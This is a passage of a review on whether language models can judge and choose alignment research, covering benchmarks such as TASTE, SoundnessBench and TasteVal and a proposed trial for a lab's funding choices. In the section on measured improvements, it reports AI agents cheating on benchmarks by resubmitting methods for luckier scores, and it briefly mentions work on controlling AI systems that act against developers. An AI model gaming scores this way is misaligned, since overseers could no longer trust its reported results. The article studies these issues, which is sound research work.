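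Fable 5's score of 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions is better evidence of skill than its overall score of 60%, because it is hard to explain by luck. If both figures come from the same runs, the model got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that on these pairs, models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5's overall score also rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, but most other models did not benefit from reasoning more.

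The gap between models and people is also uncertain. Four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the estimate for researchers fell to about 70%. With only 52 pairs left, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The wording of the task matters about as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's rating and 62% when asked for its own opinion. Kimi K3 reached 66% when given the scoring instructions and examples of the researchers' other ratings. But models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher liked. These shortcuts help a model predict that researcher's ratings but don't make it better at judging research.

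Newer models did not clearly agree with these researchers more than older ones did. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models at long practical tasks.

Critics object that neither the researchers nor the models could assess the proposals thoroughly. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote a short justification and could not search the literature. Both had to judge novelty largely from memory, which Zyskind's experiments suggest is unreliable for models. The models also did not discuss the proposals, so a fairer conclusion is that they did worse than researchers who had done so with a colleague.

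TASTE avoids the common problem of models having learned the answers in training, because the researchers' ratings were new and unpublished. But nobody carried out the proposals, so the ratings are first impressions of the kind that proved unreliable in the experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. A model that matched the ratings perfectly would have learned experienced researchers' preferences, including the mistaken ones.

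### Citations

Citations are easier to collect than expert ratings and cover completed work. A benchmark called TastyBench ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly each gained citations in its first 15 months. All the papers were on ways to improve language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. A model read short descriptions of two papers at a time and chose the more promising project, and the benchmark combined these choices into the model's own ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly.

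Two of the leaks described earlier apply here. The models came out in 2025, so their training data may have included the papers and later work that praised or built on them. The developers also considered only papers that already had at least 20 citations, and nobody choosing a project in 2024 could have known which papers would reach that number.

This selection hides the risk of failure. Suppose ten groups try direction A. One paper gets 200 citations and the other nine get five each, an average of 24.5. Ten other groups try direction B, and each paper gets 50. The benchmark would include only the 200-citation paper from direction A, so A would look four times as good as B, even though a group choosing B could expect about twice as many citations.

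Leaks usually make a good score less convincing. Here, the models scored poorly even though they may have read the papers, which is stronger evidence against them than a poor score on unseen papers would be. But the selection also removed the obvious failures, which made the task harder. When Gu and Krenn left out the concept pairs that never became linked, their citation forecasts also looked much worse.

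Even a perfect score on TastyBench would not show that a model could choose good alignment research, because the benchmark's papers are about making models more capable. Citation speed is also an imperfect measure of a paper's value, since a method that is easy to reuse can gather citations quickly, while a study that stops one company from releasing a dangerous model may get few.

### Authors' own next steps

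Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that citations also reflect how well known a paper's authors and their laboratories are. Instead of using citations, they compared models' choices with the next steps that researchers recommended in their own papers.

The researchers tested eight models on questions drawn from 19 machine learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. For each question, a model read a project's goal and main results, then chose between two next steps, one from the paper's section on future work and one from a similar paper. For example, one project had trained AI agents to search biomedical papers. The next step from its paper was to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as ways to follow citations. The alternative was to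 let experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

The models judged all 80 pairs in both orders, and a choice counted as agreement only if the model picked the authors' suggestion both times. Agreement ranged from 45.0% to 67.5%. Trehan and Chopra compare this with a chance score of 25%, which is too low because, as in Mule and colleagues' tests, the models usually made the same choice in both orders. Allowing for this, the weakest model was only 4–9 percentage points better than chance, while the best was about 25 points better.

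In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' suggestion was closer in wording or meaning to the project description. A program that always picked the closer option would have scored 80% and beaten them all, without assessing which direction was worth pursuing. Trehan and Chopra caution that the differences in similarity were small. Still, a future model could improve its score a great deal just by favoring suggestions closer to the existing project.

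A model that disagrees with the authors isn't necessarily wrong, and Trehan and Chopra don't count disagreement as an error. For 24 pairs, at least four models chose the alternative in both orders. The alternatives they chose often involved testing a result at larger scale or in more settings. In a small trial, ten people also chose the authors' suggestion only 61% of the time. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so chance was 50%.

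The authors may not have pursued their own suggestion, since future-work sections sometimes serve to acknowledge a limitation or leave a problem to others. A record of what each group worked on afterwards would be a better measure of its choices, but it would not show whether those choices were good.

### Completing a safety paper's plan

A study posted on a forum used four recent alignment papers to test a narrower kind of planning. The researchers showed seven models only each paper's main finding and asked what further experiments the authors should run. Each model could submit up to 64 proposals, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any of them matched the experiments the researchers had withheld.

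Results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. Fable 5 did no better than the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers.

A model given 64 attempts can propose an important experiment even if it can't distinguish important experiments from unimportant ones. If it finds six of a paper's 12 hidden experiments this way, a researcher still has to pick them out from dozens of other proposals. Some of the others may also be good experiments that aren't in the paper.

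The study also led to a debate about memorisation. The developers had first asked the models whether they recognised each paper, and two models answered yes for one that came out after their training ended. A critic pointed out that they could not have recognised it. The developers then asked the models to name each paper's authors from its title. Three models named four of the five authors of one paper, but most of that team had also written a well-known earlier paper on a related subject, so the models could have guessed the names.

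The critic suggested a better check, giving a model the title and authors and asking for details of the contents. Running the same check on a model trained before the paper existed could show how many details a model can guess. Both sides thought memorisation had probably not affected the results. The models also did worst on the paper whose authors they could name, the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

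### Reviewers' scores

Before choosing the best proposal, a researcher can reject those whose experiments could not answer the question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether models can do this. It uses 1,099 submissions from 2022–2026 to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, whose reviewers had scored each paper for soundness. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper and left out the results. Papers averaging at least 3 for soundness counted as sound and those averaging at most 2 as unsound. The benchmark excludes papers in between.

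Twelve models first gave an ordinary assessment of the proposals, then assessed them again under a strict prompt that said to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. The last column of the table averages the share of sound proposals approved and the share of unsound ones rejected. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Average of the two success rates |
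|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 59% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 74.6% | 35.4% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 97.2% | 71.8% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 69% |

The strict prompt made the models reject far more proposals but, on average, did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, while GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

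Suppose an AI system writes 100 proposals, of which 20 are sound. At the average rates for the ordinary prompt, a model would approve 18 sound proposals and 59 unsound ones, so 24% of the approved proposals would be sound, compared with 20% before the check. With the strict prompt, it would approve 7 sound proposals and 16 unsound ones. The share of sound proposals would rise to 31%, but the model would reject 13 of the 20 sound proposals.

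The reviewers had read the full papers, including results the models could not see, so they may have scored some papers low because of mistakes in carrying out a reasonable plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. By these labels, the models still approved 64.8% of the unsound proposals. Many of the papers are also old enough that the models may have seen them in training, but the models remained too optimistic on a subset where this was less likely.

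A soundness score also doesn't measure whether the question is important. An experiment can be well designed but answer a question that makes no difference to safety. A reliable soundness check would therefore rule out some bad alignment research proposals, but it would not rank the rest.

### Measured improvements

The results look very different when models can run experiments and measure what happens. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, such as deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 to invent training methods for small open models.

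Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They reviewed the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five safety benchmarks. They could see one another's results and build on the most successful methods. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

Each method was scored by the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that it closed. In different runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents' best methods closed about 23% and 29% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

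For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety suggested 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing any results, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by three percentage points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. The held-out benchmark makes it unlikely that luck explains the improvements over the untrained models, but the exact size of the agents' lead over the human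 ideas is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point, and found similar performance. They conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of task. But people had already chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks, so the agents did not have to decide which problems were important.

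Benchmarks can also reward cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a luckier score. None of the methods they report came from a cheating attempt. They warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that even the held-out tests only approximate how a model will behave in use.

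### Choosing experiments on a fixed problem

The agents' success could come from good choices, fast programming or the number of attempts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choice from programming. The model being evaluated designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every test, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks cover AI development in general, including making models resist adversarial prompts, and each allows 40 hours of computing on one processor.

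One study measured how much computing a model needed to match a human expert's score. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the best expert attempt at each task set the score to match. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than the expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). On average, it would take about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40.

This is good evidence that a model can choose experiments well when it gets quick feedback on a fixed problem. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks whose results are easy to check. Their definition of research taste includes the choice of problem, but they measure only the design and interpretation of experiments.

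The speed at which models reach a given score has also improved faster than their final scores. Since December 2025, the best models' advantage in computing has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

### Why these results don't conflict

A model can do badly on TASTE and still find excellent training methods because it doesn't have to recognise a good idea in advance if it can test many. Suppose only 2% of possible methods work well and an agent can't tell which. With one attempt, it has a 2% chance of finding one. With 150 independent attempts, its chance of finding at least one is

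$$1 - 0.98^{150} = 0.95.$$

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did better than blind search, since they read the literature and learned from earlier results. But the example shows why their success is weak evidence of how well they could judge a proposal before testing it.

Testing many ideas is much harder when each is a whole research project. The proposals in TASTE were for projects that two people could complete in four months, so completing 150 of them would take one person 100 years. AI agents could make this much faster, but some experiments would still take a long time to run, and many projects have no score that would identify the best result.

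The low scores on TASTE show that models often disagree with a few researchers, who often disagree with one another. The scores don't prove that models are bad at choosing directions either, because the models' choices might turn out better or worse than the researchers' if someone carried out the proposals. Until then, the evidence supports using AI agents to search for solutions to problems that people have chosen and can measure, but gives little reason to let them choose the problems.

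Even when research results can be measured, judgment will matter more as experiments become slower. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, which would make hundreds of trials impractical. They suggest training models to predict which methods will work so that agents can test the most promising ones first. The developers of such a research forecaster would have to show that it can predict results it has not already seen.

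## Designing a trial for a system that chooses alignment research

Suppose a laboratory funds 40 alignment projects a year and wants to know whether a language model should help choose them. The model has done well in a backtest where it ranked pairs of research topics. This result is a poor reason to let it allocate the budget, because the faults of such tests are more serious in alignment research than in most fields where researchers have measured them.

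### Where alignment research appears

Databases of papers cover only part of the field. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) collected 707 papers from the preprint site arXiv, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and 1,326 items from blogs. Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so a concept graph built from arXiv alone would make theoretical topics look less studied than they are. The balance between the two sites may have changed since 2022.

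Newer collections have similar gaps. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its maker started with about 350 papers, collected those that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out the ones on AI safety. Blog posts and work outside arXiv are underrepresented, and at first the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for its articles on interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

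*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* searched more widely. Its *Methodology* page describes gathering over 3,000 links from arXiv, forums, blogs and Twitter. Automated sorting left out relevant work, so the team went through the links again by hand. Even so, a member of one listed group reported that the review gave three of the group's outputs correct links but titles that a language model seemed to have invented.

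Companies also keep some work private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. None was mainly about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers. A program would treat that as an open area, but a company could have been working on it without publishing. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing can help competitors, or help attackers get around a safety technique.

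Negative results are especially easy to miss. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted replications and negative results on the Alignment Forum because the results did not meet its bar for a paper. A forecaster that misses such a negative result may lead the laboratory to repeat the failed work.

Old links are also easy to miss when researchers use different vocabularies. Some academics write about "steerability" where others write about alignment. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that the literatures on AI safety and AI ethics are largely separate, with 83.1% of connections staying within one group. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* leaves out articles that have no English title or abstract. Because so many old links could be missed, counting rediscoveries as new could inflate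 a forecaster's precision even more than in power engineering.

The field is also small and young, so there are few past outcomes to test a forecaster on and few experts who have no stake in the choices. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, though commenters think its estimate is too low. By that estimate, a laboratory that moved 30 people to a new topic would be moving 5% of the field.

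### A popular method with disappointing results

Sparse autoencoders show how far the attention a method gets can differ from its usefulness. They break a model's internal activity into many features, in the hope that people can interpret each one. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls them the "hot topic" of the previous year and a half in interpretability, but notes that few studies had rigorously compared them with standard methods.

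In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared classifiers for detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. A simple classifier applied directly to the model's internal activity was nearly perfect. Classifiers that used about 20 sparse-autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the new ones. The team moved away from basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

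In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose key parts they had fixed at or near random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to a model, against 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of the four designs found only 7–9% of those features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data.

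A program that forecast the surge of papers on sparse autoencoders would have scored well in a backtest, and a laboratory that followed its forecast would have joined the surge. That might still have been a reasonable bet, since Smith and colleagues don't think the method is useless and it took considerable work to discover its limits. But the number of papers was not evidence that the method made AI systems safer.

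### Forecasts that direct money

If a laboratory acts on a forecast of attention, it also changes the outcome. Suppose each of ten topics has a 20% chance of attracting a paper from other researchers within two years. A program picks all ten at random, and the laboratory funds a project on each, with a 90% chance of producing a paper. The chance that a topic gets at least one paper is now

$$1 - (1-0.2)(1-0.9) = 0.92.$$

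The program's precision is 92%, although it has no skill. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways a prediction can succeed, learning and steering. Learning means predicting what would have happened anyway, which accounts for 20 of the 92 percentage points. Steering means changing the outcome to fit the prediction, which accounts for the other 72.

A public forecast can even come exactly true because someone published it. Let $\hat{y}$ be the forecast share of researchers who will work on a topic and $y$ the share who do. If

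$$y = 0.1 + 0.5\hat{y},$$

a forecast of 20% produces a share of 20%, but only 10% would have chosen the topic without a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that such a point always exists if the outcome, as a share between 0 and 1, changes continuously with the forecast. Some forecasts have the opposite effect, as when drivers crowd onto a road after hearing that it will be clear. Researchers might likewise avoid a topic that they expect to be crowded.

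People can adapt to a prediction even if it has often been wrong. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system repeatedly made the same prediction about which of two options people would choose. When it predicted one of the options, people chose that option more and more often, so the system's accuracy rose although it had learned nothing. When it predicted the other, its accuracy stayed about the same.

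*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a self-fulfilling forecast can be useful. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a shared plan for chip companies, but everyone in that industry wanted better chips. If alignment researchers all move to a topic because a forecast named it, they are better coordinated but may be working on the wrong problem. They may also narrow the field, since *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) finds that research using AI already concentrates on popular topics.

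### Training on a leaky score

Leakage does more damage when developers use a backtest to select or train a model. Suppose a laboratory compares 100 versions of a model. Their real forecasting skill varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the benefit they get from a leak varies independently with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the best version will on average beat the mean by

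$$2.5 \times \sqrt{2^2+4^2} \approx 11$$

percentage points. Real skill accounts for only a fifth of the combined variance, so only about 2 of the 11 points would carry over to a real forecast.

Training can strengthen a small exploit more than selection can, because each round rewards whatever raised the score. For example, a model trained with a concept list from after the cutoff, which leaves out concepts that failed, would learn to recommend rare concepts. Today's literature has not been filtered this way, so following the model's recommendations would send money to obscure topics that mostly fail.

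Sorting the training examples by date does not fully solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues explain that a model trained on events in order already knows about last month when it forecasts this month, so it practices only short-range forecasts. A laboratory that wants three-year forecasts needs training examples with a three-year gap between what the model knows and the outcome it forecasts.

Developers have started to train models to choose research. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), models from three families use later evidence to vote on which of two proposals was better, and another model learns from the votes. This is a legitimate use of hindsight, but that model also learns any bias in the evidence, such as a preference for famous authors. *MIRAI* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict high-impact research and then generates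 new directions that should score well. Such a system searches for directions that its predictor rates highly, including those it overrates.

### Fixing the literature and the candidates

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes the closest published model for a trial, a protocol for testing programs that look for fast-growing medical topics. The tester fixes the date, the list of candidates, the rule for success and the comparison with chance before anyone can know the results. The laboratory would need a different rule for success, because the protocol measures growth in the literature, but it could keep the rest.

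Whoever runs the trial would start with a dated snapshot of the papers, forum posts, internal reports and negative results they can obtain, with a separate date for each version of a document. They have to keep their own copy because databases change. When Gracia reran a program after several weeks of updates to PubMed, an index of medical papers, the program chose the same 20 topics, but eight of them changed position.

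Next, researchers and models would write proposals, say 200 in all, and an editor would put them into the same format and remove the writers' names. A separate group would screen the proposals for feasibility, risk and earlier work. To find earlier work, the screeners would list several terms for each proposal's central idea, including terms used in AI ethics, computer security and statistics, and search for all of them. They would also ask people at other laboratories whether they had tried the idea. They would record what they searched so that readers can tell what "nothing found" covers.

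The right baseline is random choice from this screened list. On Gracia's benchmark of past years, one program found 85 fast-growing topics in 120 attempts. Random choice from all medical topics would have found 1.8, so the program looks 47 times better than chance. But random choice from the program's own list of candidates would have found 26.7, so its ranking was only about three times better than chance, and the rest of its advantage came from screening the candidates. In the laboratory's trial, too, a model could look skilled only because people had already removed the bad proposals.

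### Choosing in advance

Four methods would then choose from the same list:

- the model, working from the snapshot;
- experienced researchers, with enough time to search the literature and discuss the proposals;
- a popularity rule that picks the topics with the fastest recent growth in papers and posts;
- a random draw.

The popularity rule shows whether the model adds anything to a count of papers. If the model compares proposals in pairs, the trial should present each pair in both orders, because swapping the options changes many models' answers. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of 502 questions about choices in research and engineering, uses both orders.

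Each method would also give every proposal a probability of success, so that the laboratory could later check how accurate the probabilities were. The laboratory would register the choices and probabilities with an outside party before any project began. Gracia instead published a timestamped digital fingerprint of each list, which proves that the list existed on that date without revealing its contents.

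The laboratory should also decide in advance what to do with the result. It might give the model control of part of the budget if the model beats the experts, use it as an adviser if it beats only the popularity rule and the random draw, and drop it if it beats neither.

### Carrying out and judging the projects

Every project would get the same money, computing and time. The laboratory would assign teams at random, as Si, Yang and Hashimoto did, and would not tell them which method had chosen their project. If two methods chose the same project, one team would carry it out and the result would count for both.

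The screeners would define success for each proposal before any choices are made. A new deception detector, for example, might have to beat the simplest existing one by a stated margin on cases the team has never seen. Sparse autoencoders show why this comparison matters, since they looked good on several measures until someone tried a simpler method or a random one. The screeners must also decide whether a clear negative result counts as success. It should if it would stop the laboratory from spending more on a bad idea.

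The teams would describe their methods before seeing any results. Chen and colleagues required this of their AI agents and locked each description, so the agents could not invent a justification afterwards. Judges who don't know how each project was chosen would then apply the success rules to the final reports.

### How many projects the trial needs

A model that scores 60% on 92 pairs, as the best one did on TASTE, has a standard error of

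$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} = 0.051,$$

or about 5 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 50% to 70%, which runs from no skill to quite a lot. If a model's true score were 60%, a test with 92 pairs would distinguish it from a coin only about half the time.

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true score $p$ from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

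$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

pairs. The last column of the table is the number of projects if a laboratory carries out both proposals in every pair instead of asking experts which is better.

| True score | Pairs needed | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,566 |
| 60% | 194 | 388 |
| 65% | 85 | 170 |
| 70% | 47 | 94 |

At 40 projects a year, testing a model with a true score of 60% would take almost ten years. The formula also assumes that pairs are independent, which isn't true if proposals recur, as they do in the benchmark by Baig and colleagues. If pairs came in groups of ten and results within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the trial would need about 370 pairs instead of 194.

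Comparing the model with the experts takes no fewer projects. If 45% of the model's projects succeeded and 30% of the experts' did, the laboratory would need 163 projects from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Scoring projects on a scale instead of passing or failing them would reduce the number needed to detect the same difference to about 99 from each, if the scores follow a normal distribution.

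The laboratory could save more by carrying out only the projects on which the methods disagree. If the model and the experts would fund the same 60 projects out of 100, those 60 can't show which chooses better. An overall difference of 15 percentage points would have to come from the other 40, where it would be 37.5 points and much easier to see.

AI agents could carry out some short projects cheaply. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. But using agents would limit the trial to projects that they can do well, and a model that chooses well among those projects may choose poorly among the rest.

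If the laboratory tests several models, it also needs to compare the winner's score with the best score that luck would produce across all of them. Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and each time kept the best score of any method tried. The highest score from any shuffle was 47 successes, well below the actual 85. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but shuffling doesn't remove any leakage from the backtest, and Gracia developed the program knowing the outcomes.

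### When outcomes take years

Because many alignment projects concern future AI systems, the laboratory has to judge them by outcomes it can observe sooner. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for grounding research in measurable tasks connected to a safety goal. For example, a team could train a model to hide an aim and measure how often a new method finds it.

The laboratory could score each project after six months on such a task, after a year on whether another team has reproduced the result, and after three years on whether anyone has used the method to make a real system safer. It should name all three outcomes at the start. It can also check how often early success in older projects led to later use. If the two are hardly related, the six-month scores are a poor basis for choosing a model.

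The model in the trial will be obsolete by the time three-year results arrive. Results for Gracia's sealed lists are similarly delayed, with due dates in early 2029 and early 2030. The laboratory can reduce the problem by keeping the results private and letting newer models choose from the original list and snapshot. A newer model can still be tested fairly if its training ended before any results existed, or if the results and later related work stayed out of its training data.

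One round of projects isn't enough, however large it is. Paleka and colleagues explain that a forecaster can rank first by betting everything on one uncertain event that affects many questions. A model might similarly choose only projects that depend on AI systems continuing to reason in readable text. Most of those projects would succeed or fail together, so forty of them would provide little more evidence than a single bet. The laboratory should therefore run several rounds with different starting dates and check how many of each method's choices rest on the same assumption.

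### Using the model as one adviser

The laboratory has to choose projects in the meantime, and even a model that is less accurate than its researchers can help. Suppose two researchers each pick the better of two proposals 77% of the time, and a model does so 60% of the time. If all three make errors independently, the researchers disagree on about 35% of pairs. Settling those disagreements with a coin flip gives an overall accuracy of 77%, while settling them with the model gives 80.5%. Letting the model decide every pair would reduce accuracy to 60%.

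These figures are based on the TASTE scores, which measure agreement rather than results. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Pairs that divide researchers are probably harder than average, and the model might do no better than chance on them. In that case, using it only to settle disagreements would barely reduce accuracy, while letting it make all the decisions would reduce accuracy a lot.

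Ajith and colleagues warn that people could misuse wrong forecasts to make decisions. To limit this risk, researchers should record their own choices before seeing the model's, since people may follow an AI prediction even after it has repeatedly failed. The laboratory can also give the model tasks that are easier to check, such as finding earlier work on the same idea under another name or listing reasons why a proposal might fail.

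The laboratory should also reserve part of its budget for projects chosen by neither the model nor the popularity rule. Delaney and colleagues recommend that funders support some projects that seem unlikely to work but would matter a great deal if they did, and that they make different bets from the leading companies. If the laboratory chose four of its 40 projects at random from the screened list each year, it would have 20 randomly chosen projects after five years. That is too few to detect small differences, but it would provide some evidence of what happens to proposals that neither the laboratory's researchers nor the model would have picked.
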